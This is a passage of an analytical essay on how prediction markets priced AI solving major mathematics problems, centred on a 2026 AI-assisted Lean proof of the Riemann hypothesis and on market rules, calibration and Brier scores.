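Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, along with a four-page note. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper.

The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of standard mathematics, certified the proof a day later. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also covers the theorem's wording, because a Lean proof can be free of errors and still prove the wrong statement. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one.

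Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that also passed every check.

Experts had not expected this. In August Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis, but Claude gave up and instead proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros have a real part of 1/2, up from 41.6%. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as of July, and in about 2035 just before Alpöge's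 announcement. He added that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

### What traders expected

The last known Manifold prices were low as well, though most date from well before the proof.

| Market | Price | Traders | Total bets | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes out a proof of the hypothesis by the end of 2025 | 1% | 178 | Ṁ190,000 | 2025 or earlier |
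| OpenAI is first to prove the hypothesis, before 2027 | 3% | 38 | Ṁ4,700 | Spring 2026 |
| Proof by 2028, found by AI alone | 3% | 20 | Ṁ363 | October 2025 or earlier |
| Proof by 2028, found by people and AI together | 8% | 20 | Ṁ363 | October 2025 or earlier |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030 | 31% | 173 | Ṁ66,000 | July 2025 |
| AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | 21% | 31 | — | June 2026 |

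The first market, Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, was by far the largest. It required very little of the AI, which could have qualified by reproducing a human's proof from memory. One trader remarked that the question was essentially whether anyone would prove the hypothesis. The creator disagreed, expecting about a year of peer review and wider checking, during which web searches would still describe the problem as unsolved. Nobody had a proof by the deadline, so NO was correct and the 1% price has a Brier score of 0.0001. Even a deadline of late 2026 would have led to NO, because the rules left the decision to the Clay Mathematics Institute.

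Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* should also resolve NO. Under its rules, a valid proof from anyone else automatically resolves the market NO, and Alpöge works for a competitor. The rules don't require journal publication or any particular division of labor between people and AI, so the market can resolve now. Its price was 5% when 25 people had traded, and 3% in spring 2026.

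One trader in that market put the chance of YES for the year below 1 in 100,000, in response to a clip of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, talking about a proof in two to five years. Another comment called Brockman's answer "content-free nonsense". The bet against OpenAI was right, but the estimate was surely far too low. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems on 6 October 2026, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline of the discovery begins with an OpenAI result announced that day.

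In the older copy of Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, traders seem to have missed a flaw in the rules. The market resolves N/A if nobody proves the hypothesis in time. "No proof" could therefore never pay a profit, because its holders would get a refund if no proof appeared and lose everything if one did. According to Manifold, "no proof" stood at 75% after Ṁ282 in bets, with a human–AI collaboration at 20% and an AI alone at 3%. Only Ṁ81 in further bets took "no proof" to 86% and collaboration down to 8%.

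Traders who noticed this would have priced "no proof" at 0% and the other three answers at a combined 100%. In the later copy, those three add up to 14%, including 3% for a proof by people alone. Dividing each price by 14% gives a 57% chance for collaboration and 21% each for AI alone and people alone. So traders thought a proof was unlikely, but that if one came, it would most likely be from a collaboration.

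Manifold users also offered a bounty, *250 mana for the first viable proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. It began at Ṁ250, and a copy of the page from February 2026 shows Ṁ1,700 unclaimed.

### Peer review and the Clay Institute

A market that requires journal publication has to stay open until the proof is published, even if the proof has passed computer checks. The 2028 market requires peer review, publication in a prestigious journal and recognition by leading experts. Of these, only expert recognition is arguably in place. The market's title includes "by 2028", but its page lists a closing date in 2029, so the deadline may be the end of 2028 or the end of 2027.

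Someone also has to write the article. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and doesn't fully prove any of them, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those steps. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof greatly, perhaps very soon. The code shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, which supports his prediction, although a referee may still not be able to follow the shorter version.

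The largest Millennium Prize market, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, requires similar evidence. It accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted" submission to the Clay Institute, and the document must also show that an AI generated the proof. The second option adds almost nothing, because a solution that met it would normally have met the first years earlier. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the institute takes no direct submissions and considers a solution only after a refereed journal or similar outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have broadly accepted it.

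For the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept the Riemann proof before 2030, a journal would have to publish it by the end of 2027 and the institute would have to decide at once. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and won the prize more than seven years later. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute calls Alpöge's announcement historic but expects an "arduous" journey to human understanding, and defends the "unhurried" process of evaluation.

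The market's deadline rule is also ambiguous. It requires a "qualifying proof" to become publicly available before 2030. If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2031, a YES holder could argue that the proof had been public since 2026, and a NO holder could reply that it didn't qualify until the journal published it. The creator could prevent this dispute by stating now whether the deadline applies to the proof's first public release or to its journal publication.

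Other creators avoided the problem. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* expressly doesn't require recognition by the Clay Institute. Two markets on the year of the first AI solution also differed in how much recognition they required, but traders gave the stricter one the higher probability. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* required a peer-reviewed paper or official acceptance, and in July 2025 traders gave 2025–2029 a 55% chance. A market with almost the same title accepted a preprint, which is easier to produce, but Manifold shows it at only 31% for the same years.

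Any result that satisfies the stricter rules should also satisfy the looser ones, so betting against 2025–2029 in the stricter market and for it in the looser one would have cost Ṁ0.76 and paid at least Ṁ1. The stricter market had only Ṁ2,400 in total bets.

Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had a much earlier deadline, June 2025. Traders bet Ṁ19,000 on it, and it resolved NO on 1 July. Its description leaves out P versus NP and lists "the Diophantine Equation", which isn't one of the seven problems. If an AI had solved P versus NP before the deadline, traders would have had to argue over whether the title or the list took priority.

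### A second Millennium problem

The Millennium markets can also resolve YES through problems other than the Riemann hypothesis. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. A group of its AI agents found a case in which they do, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until part of the fluid moves infinitely fast. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the company checked the work in Lean. Both Smithsonian and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted a dispute over who deserved credit.

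An older Manifold market, *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, was about solutions before 2030. One trader there counted 500 years of combined work on the problems and one solution. With six problems and seven years left, this gives 6 × 7 / 500, or about 8%, though the trader wrote 9%. A second trader wrote that buying YES took either extreme fear of AI or insanity, and a third thought Navier–Stokes might be solved this decade. The base rate was a reasonable starting point, but relying on it meant assuming that mathematicians' tools would not change.

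After the Riemann proof, traders elsewhere may have made the opposite mistake. Mowshowitz quotes a report that on a real-money market, the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. He thinks this was an overreaction, but that 5% had been too low.

### How much of the proof was Alpöge's

The journal requirements only delay these markets' resolution, but Alpöge's own contribution could change the answer. The last known comments in the markets predate the proof, so any decision about his role has to rest on the written rules and what traders had already heard.

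Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. He credits Claude with dozens of striking steps and singles out its proposal to repeat a construction called a theta lift √X times for a sum of length X. Häggström describes Alpöge's part as "judicious and patient prompting".

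In the Millennium market for 2030, people may prompt the model as long as they add "no new mathematical insights". Choosing which two ideas to combine, and where to apply them, sounds like an insight even if someone gave it to Claude as a prompt. As Alpöge describes it, the Riemann proof probably fails this condition, even if a journal publishes it. The Navier–Stokes solution is a better candidate if OpenAI's agents worked without such guidance.

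The creator gave similar answers in a related Manifold market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* One trader bought NO there because AI and people working together should succeed before AI alone. Another asked what would happen if an AI played a major role but the prize went to the person who used it. The creator replied that a human "cannot provide any part of the solution". An older version of the rules, preserved by Manifold, banned all human assistance while the AI was solving the problem, so the later version at least allowed prompts.

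A rule that separates prompts from insights is hard to apply, because people can guide an AI to the right path without writing a formula. In a market on a Millennium solution by the end of 2028, the creator said that a plain statement of the problem that an undergraduate could follow would be an acceptable prompt. A trader objected in Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* that a few clear cases on either side gave no way to judge a new one. Alpöge's weeks of joint work with Claude would be hard to judge for this reason. When Claude improved the bound on the zeros in August, however, the people involved did little beyond urging it to keep going, according to Scientific American. That is close to what these creators had in mind, but the result didn't solve a prize problem.

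The 2028 market handles a joint proof better because it has a separate answer for collaboration. "AI Model" requires an AI that worked "(mostly) independently", while "Human-AI Collaboration" requires substantial contributions from both the human and the AI. Alpöge set the direction and Claude did most of the subsequent work, so collaboration fits better. Someone who bought that answer at 8% would get back about twelve times their mana, provided a journal publishes the proof in time.

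Another Manifold market, *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?*, was at 76% in April 2025, with 274 traders. It requires that the AI's key idea can be summarized within 5,000 words and 2,000 mathematical symbols. A mathematician given that summary a few years earlier would probably have been able to finish the proof within a year, without modern AI. The Riemann proof seems unlikely to meet this condition at present, since its short version still runs to 76,000 lines. The condition could become easier to meet years after the discovery if mathematicians simplify the proof.

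### Van Doorn's 129 conjectures

Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, wrote a broader market and promised not to bet on it. It covers the 129 conjectures that a Wikipedia page listed as open on 1 August 2025. If an AI posts a valid proof of any of them, every answer for a later year resolves YES. For example, a qualifying proof from 2026 would resolve every answer from "before 2027" to "before 2040". The market uses the date the proof was posted, even if it is accepted later.

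In Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, "Before 2027" was at 18% in a copy from October 2025 and 13% in a copy from December. CoinRithm's page of the same title recorded that it reached 29% in spring 2026 and stood at 21% in early June. A price of 21% is very pessimistic, because it would imply an average chance of less than 0.2% for each conjecture if the conjectures were independent.

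AI then settled at least four of them in under five months.

| Conjecture | Date in 2026 | Result | AI involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | 19 July | False | Claude Fable 5, used by Alpöge |
| Unique games conjecture | 6 October | True | OpenAI's AI |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | True | Claude, with Alpöge |
| Invariant subspace problem | 2 December | The answer is no | An internal Anthropic model |

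If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of four or more successes would have been about 1 in 10,000. But a model good enough to settle one conjecture is likely to settle others, so traders had reason to expect either no successes or several at once.

Van Doorn's rules require acceptance by a majority of mathematicians, and he planned to leave time for disputes. The Jacobian conjecture was probably the first to meet this requirement. The conjecture is that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse, so a single counterexample refutes it, and others can check one by direct calculation. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the result had been verified by the next morning in London. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* credits Alpöge with using the model to find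 the counterexample, so there is again a question of how much he contributed.

A rule van Doorn added in March 2026 is also hard to apply to a counterexample. If a conjecture has several versions, the rule requires a proof of all of them or of the strongest one. This makes sense for proofs, because the strongest version is the hardest to prove. But that version is also the easiest to refute, because it claims the most. "Solve" in the title suggests that a refutation counts, but the rules mention only proofs.

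According to Manifold, a joint proof is likely to qualify only if the AI did more than 90% of the work, but van Doorn didn't say how he would measure this. The Riemann proof passes easily if work is measured by volume. Even if the work began with the first item on Alpöge's timeline, 17 million lines in 45 days is almost 380,000 lines a day. If work is measured by ideas, the result depends on how much weight each idea gets. For example, if Alpöge supplied two ideas and Claude supplied thirty, Claude's share is 94% if all the ideas count equally, but 88% if each of Alpöge's counts twice as much as each of Claude's.

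Another clause added in March lets van Doorn treat a proof as a collaboration if it depends on human-written work less than three months old. Alpöge's timeline starts 45 days before the release, but its first item came from OpenAI, and the clause doesn't apply to that result if AI wrote it. Alpöge also says one of his two starting ideas was new, so where that idea came from could matter.

Van Doorn may not need to settle any of this for the Riemann proof. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes how OpenAI released its proof of the unique games conjecture with a Lean version. For the invariant subspace problem, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's model found the argument and its researchers then confirmed it. The paper lists Claude as author. That leaves little room for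 a dispute over human help, although mathematicians have had only days to examine the paper. If a trader gave each of the four results just an even, independent chance of meeting van Doorn's rules, "before 2027" would be worth about 94%.

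## Which biases the outcomes reveal

Manifold's record on AI is mixed. In early June 2026, traders gave AI a 21% chance of proving any of Floris van Doorn's 129 conjectures before 2027, and by December it had settled at least four. Traders also seem to have underestimated AI in the markets on olympiad medals, but several other markets overestimated it.

### Scoring the resolved markets

The first seven prices below date from five to nine months before the outcome, and the last four from the final weeks before it. Where no ruling is known, the result listed is what the market's written rules imply.

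| Market | Time before outcome | Price | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, olympiad gold | About 6 months | 82% | YES | 0.0324 |
| jack, olympiad gold | 6 months | 77% | YES | 0.0529 |
| Pfau, ARC Grand Prize by end of 2025 | 9 months | 29% | NO | 0.0841 |
| ARC Grand Prize before January 2026 | 9 months | 12% | NO | 0.0144 |
| Bayesian, winning ARC-AGI-2 score of 50% | 5 months | 17% | NO | 0.0289 |
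| ARC Grand Prize before January 2027 | 8 months | 45% | YES | 0.3025 |
| OpenAI first to prove the Riemann hypothesis | 7 months | 3% | NO | 0.0009 |
| Bing runs on GPT-4 (middle of 50–60%) | Up to 5 weeks | 55% | YES | 0.2025 |
| Chen, olympiad gold | 1 week | 45% | YES | 0.3025 |
| jack, olympiad gold | 10 days | 38% | YES | 0.3844 |
| ARC Grand Prize before January 2026 | About a month | 9% | NO | 0.0081 |

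A week before OpenAI's announcement, Chen's market stood at 45%. A YES outcome counts as 1, so the market's score is (1 − 0.45)² = 0.3025. If no AI had won gold, the score would have been 0.45² = 0.2025. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 45% should expect a score of 0.45 × 0.3025 + 0.55 × 0.2025, or about 0.25, which is only slightly better than the market's 0.30.

The seven earlier prices have an average Brier score of 0.07. They average 38%, and three of the seven markets (43%) resolved YES, so they don't lean noticeably toward YES or NO. The four late prices average 37%, but three of those markets resolved YES, and the average score is 0.22, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. The prices in both olympiad markets got much worse as the event approached, when they should have improved.

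A single market could change these averages substantially. The table omits van Doorn's market because he hasn't ruled on it. If he resolves "before 2027" YES, the June price of 21% will score 0.6241, and including it would roughly double the earlier group's average to 0.14.

### What so few markets can show

An event priced at 45% should happen nearly half the time, so a YES at that price is only weak evidence that the price was wrong. The late prices cover only three separate events, because Chen's and jack's markets depended on the same contest. If the prices for those three events were exactly right, the chance of these combined results would be 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.91, or about 23%.

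The earlier prices cover four events. All three NO results for the 2025 ARC contest follow from the same winning score, 24%. With 100 unrelated markets priced near 50%, chance alone typically moves the share of YES results by five percentage points. Detecting a ten-point bias with reasonable confidence would take about 100 such markets.

People also tend to remember surprises. Suppose 100 unrelated markets are correctly priced at 20%, and 20 resolve YES. If people later talk about half of those 20 but only a tenth of the 80 that resolved NO, the famous markets will be ten YES markets and eight NO markets. More than half of them will have resolved YES, even though 20% was the right price.

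Companies can select examples too. Manifold's *Calibration* presents four successes, including a market that gave the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried a 5–10% chance of a felony conviction a month before any news of wrongdoing. These selected successes are no better as evidence than a list of failures.

### Calibration across thousands of markets

Manifold has claimed that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. The claim appears, for example, on the page for *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test*, a market with four traders. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so the figure only makes sense for groups of markets, and any one price can still be far off.

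A site could also pass this test even if its traders knew nothing about individual questions. If 36% of all markets resolve YES and every price is 36%, calibration is perfect, but the Brier score is 0.36 × 0.64, or 0.23. Manifold reports a better overall score, 0.173, so its traders seem to know something about individual questions. The company calculates this from a sample of about 91,000 trades in markets with at least 15 traders. Counting trades gives busy markets more weight, so thousands of data points may depend on one outcome.

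An independent analysis, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, counts each market once and separates the results by topic. It excludes markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. On average, prices were about 8 percentage points too high three days after a market opened, 6 points too high halfway through its life, and 1 point too high three days before it resolved. Traders on the site as a whole therefore expected too much to happen, whereas people say that AI forecasts expect too little.

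For each topic, the analysis gives a skill score:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (b × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of markets in the topic that resolved YES. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always gives b as the probability scores 0.

| Topic tag | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill after 3 days | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
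| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| Competition math | 359 | 44.0% | 0.089 | 0.185 | 0.412 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 34.7% | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 |

AI markets are somewhat less informative than political ones early on and nearly as good by the end. At the midpoint, a skill of 0.312 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.15. Mathematics is one of the worst topics. Halfway through a typical mathematics market, the price was barely more accurate than a forecast of 35% for every market. The topic tags also cover questions unrelated to AI, but the results suggest that the olympiad markets' late swings were typical of mathematics markets.

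The analysis doesn't show whether AI markets share the lean toward YES. Part of that lean probably comes from 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions for 2024, of which only 16.3% resolved YES. Their early prices scored as badly as a forecast of about 36% for every market would have. People's optimism about their own resolutions is weak evidence of how they price AI benchmarks.

A commenter objected that the filters use facts traders couldn't have known at the time, such as how many people would eventually trade. The author agreed and decided to hide the post while looking for a better method, so the numbers are provisional. Using only resolved markets also skews the results, because a question about AI "by 2030" can resolve YES in 2026 but normally can't resolve NO until 2030. Long-dated markets that have already resolved are therefore disproportionately YES, which makes their traders look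 more pessimistic than they were. This effect can't explain the traders' lean toward YES and may hide some of it.

Older comparisons also found this bias. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* describes a systematic tendency to predict events that don't happen. It adds that in one of Astral Codex Ten's forecasting contests, Manifold did worse than a simple average of predictions from the same number of people. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compares 64 questions that appeared on both sites and gives Metaculus a mean Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107. Comparing shared questions is fairer than comparing the sites' overall scores, although the questions weren't chosen at random.

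### Fast progress and unreleased models

The best evidence that people underestimate AI comes from other forecasters. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), AI researchers, company leaders and the public. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Researchers also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

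Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd gives two reasons for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%.

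The second mistake resembles the bot's argument against the 2026 ARC Grand Prize. The bot emphasized the 61 points between 24% and 85%, but on Todd's scale that gap is less than two doublings. The scale stops working before 100%, since a score of 60% can't double, but it is still a useful warning against judging the remaining time by the number of missing points.

Alexander (2026) agrees with Todd in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Alexander notes that some experts don't think this is a general problem.

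A survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* partly supports those experts. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. The respondents did far better on FrontierMath than Todd, who forecast a lower score for a year later.

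None of these three reviews scores Manifold's prices. On mathematics, Manifold's traders were more optimistic than the people Todd describes. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of Millennium difficulty. Todd saw a 7% chance by December 2027. In July 2025 Manifold's traders put the chance at 31% before 2030, under rules that also required either a refereed paper or official acceptance, and excluded human insight. The traders' estimate may have been too low, but by less than either of the other two forecasts.

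On other questions, traders expected too much of AI. Pfau's ARC market stood at 49% a year before its deadline, and the best entry fell far short. In Manifold's companion market on the winning ARC-AGI-2 score for 2025, the prices implied an average of 41.5%, and the winner scored 24%. Traders also expected GPT-4 to come out sooner than it did and to solve the Monty Fall puzzle. If the main problem were that expectations moved too slowly, traders should have underestimated AI on these questions too.

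The olympiad shows a more specific weakness: Manifold traders tended to judge laboratories by the models they had released. In jack's market, traders posted a question about circles that o3 kept getting wrong, and a paper on how badly language models handle subtle programming problems. One trader said models were "worse than useless" for learning unfamiliar mathematics. This evidence concerned public models, but the medals went to models that nobody outside the companies had used. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, said that people at a leading laboratory usually know what AI can do months before anyone else.

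Traders did consider private systems. When they priced the market at 77% to 85%, they must have been relying heavily on AlphaProof, which the public couldn't use either. They seem to have lost confidence when DeepMind stayed silent and the public models' scores were the only new evidence. Even insiders had trouble with this forecast. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's gold, predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

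Traders were right to judge by public models when a market's rules required a public model. Lovre's olympiad market resolved NO, and one trader had correctly argued that a model strong enough for gold would cost too much to offer the public. In the Monty Fall market, traders could use a version of the model in question but were still wrong, because Microsoft had set that version up differently.

### Headlines before rules

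Individual traders repeatedly bet before reading the rules closely. In Greenblatt's market, o3's run had cost too much to qualify, and Bayesian's market excluded commercial models.

These mistakes didn't necessarily move prices for long. Bayesian's market hardly reacted to Grok 4's score. Pfau's market was 20 points lower three months after o3's record than just before it. In both cases, people who had read the rules apparently outweighed those who hadn't. Other traders can profit from a careless buyer's mistake if they have mana to spare and are paying attention.

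The error may have lasted longer in Bayesian's companion market, where the implied chance of a score of at least 50% was higher than in the yes-or-no market. The companion market had only 29 traders, and a price split across ten ranges is harder to check.

### Locked-up mana and thin trading

Traders who have to wait for their winnings want a higher return, which leaves a range of prices that nobody has reason to correct. Suppose everyone thinks an event has probability p, will be settled after T years, and could earn a yearly return of r elsewhere. They buy YES only if the price is below p / (1 + r)^T, and NO only if it is above 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T. For an event with a 60% chance and a return of 11.6%, the yearly cost of Manifold's margin loans in early 2026, the range widens quickly:

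| Wait | Prices that nobody corrects |
|---|---|
| Two months | 59% to 61% |
| One year | 54% to 64% |
| Three and a half years | 41% to 73% |

Having to wait for a payout discourages traders on both sides, so it mostly leaves prices where they are and doesn't always make distant events look too unlikely. But it keeps prices too high for long shots, as in the market on Jesus's return, and too low for near-certainties.

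This could explain much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's Turing test bet. Metaculus forecasters gave him an 85% chance of winning, and Manifold's price was 54% in June 2026. A trader who believed the 85% and bought at 54% would expect to earn about 14% a year until the end of 2029. That is only slightly more than the interest on a margin loan, and little compensation for the risk that the committee adopts a strict rule.

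Locked-up mana can't explain much of the olympiad errors. Chen's market was at 45% a week before a result that settled it, when a bet would have tied up mana for only about a week. Six months earlier, when the wait was longer, the price had been far more accurate. The ARC market for January 2026 was at 9% about a month before the contest results, and locked-up mana can't explain much of that either.

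Prices in thin markets often go wrong because nobody is watching. The expected year in "AGI When?" jumped to 2046 while Reeves's market on a similar test hardly moved. In a market on whether anyone would win the ARC Grand Prize before 2030, one Manifold user admitted "making bad trades on illiquid markets" to mess with players of a game called Predictle. Manifold argues that manipulation corrects itself because traders can profit by betting against a wrong price, but this works only if someone notices the price and the profit is worth the wait.

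In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, accuracy improves as total bets rise from Ṁ100 to Ṁ10,000, with most of the gain in the first Ṁ1,000. Above Ṁ10,000, accuracy levels off or declines. One commenter suggested that entertaining questions attract more bets and are also harder to predict. Manifold similarly says that calibration stops improving at between 10 and 20 traders, but it hasn't studied the effect of liquidity.

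The AI markets fit this pattern. About 2,900 people had traded in Chen's market when its price scored 0.3025. According to Manifold, RichBran's market on already published models had nine traders and stood at 12%, a price that would score 0.0144 if the market resolves NO. That lower score would reflect an easier question rather than better forecasters, because the rules excluded the systems most likely to win.

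A market's accuracy also depends on its age. For markets that took a year to resolve, the price a few days after opening gave almost no information beyond how often such markets resolve YES. Long-lived markets became quite accurate near the end. The price of a new market on AI in 2035 therefore deserves little trust, even if it looks precise.

### Creators and ambiguous rules

Relying on a creator's judgment can push prices toward YES or NO. Chen's rule favored YES, because either Christiano or Yudkowsky could settle the market alone. Most of the other judgment calls threatened YES holders, including Lovre's rejection of prompts with hints and the Millennium markets' ban on human insight. Some creators also acted against their own interests. Christiano conceded a bet that counted against his forecast, and Lovre offered to pay YES bettors double if a fair test proved the ruling wrong.

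Forecasters have long argued about how much such uncertainty matters. One side says it is fine if about 5% of markets end in dispute, because traders can allow for the risk, and anyone who bets on thousands of questions will win some disputes and lose others. One commenter argued that ordinary business is no more reliable, since about one Uber ride in twenty goes wrong in some obvious way.

The other side compares such a market to a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. People could still trade it, but if the price fell, nobody would know whether the cause was trouble at Google or the chief executive's hair loss. Disputes are also most likely over controversial events, where a trustworthy number would be most valuable.

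At a dispute rate of 5%, the first side has the better argument. If disputes are equally likely to end either way, the price is 0.95p + 0.025, which is never more than 2.5 points from the true probability p. The rate on large real-money sites may be lower still. *Mantic Monday*, a column from early 2026, describes several notorious disputes, including one over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, on which people bet more than $100 million. But it also notes that Polymarket resolves about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi close to 5,000. It characterizes all but one of the disputes it describes as honest disagreements about ambiguous rules, and expresses doubt that anyone can write rules for every possible situation.

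AI questions are probably much worse. One participant in the argument guessed that two-thirds of Manifold's AI questions were significantly ambiguous, compared with a third of Metaculus's. Many questions about benchmarks, for example, don't say whether a model may search the web or take a majority vote among its answers. The disputes over added code, cost limits and human help make this guess plausible. If there is a one-in-three chance that a technicality turns a success into a NO, a market on an event with a 60% chance should trade at 40%.

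Few of these ambiguities decided the result. The 2025 ARC entries fell so far short of 85% that it didn't matter which version of the test Pfau meant, and the olympiad results came too early for Chen's deadline to matter. But the ambiguities made prices harder to interpret before the markets resolved. When Pfau's market fell after o3, a reader could have concluded that traders had lost faith in AI. The comments suggest that traders expected new puzzles, but nobody can say how much of the fall each explanation accounts for. The Google security has the same problem, and allowing for the risk doesn't solve it, since the price already includes that allowance.

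Ambiguity also makes it harder for traders to bring related prices into line. In July 2025, with jack's market at 38% and Chen's at 45%, a trader could have bought YES in jack's and NO in Chen's for a total of Ṁ0.93, and the pair would have returned Ṁ1 if both markets resolved the same way. But a gold announced in the autumn could have resolved Chen's market YES and jack's NO, leaving the trader with nothing. N/A resolutions add to the risk because they refund one half of such a pair and leave the trader exposed on the other.

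The weakest argument for tolerating disputes, at least in AI markets, is that they cancel out over many bets. The same few clauses appear in many of these markets, so a trader can lose on all of them at once. Van Doorn's market, the Millennium market for 2030 and the market on who proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 all limit human help in some way. Anyone who bet on AI working alone in all three has made much the same bet three times, and the Riemann bet depends on how much of the credit for the proof belongs to Alpöge.
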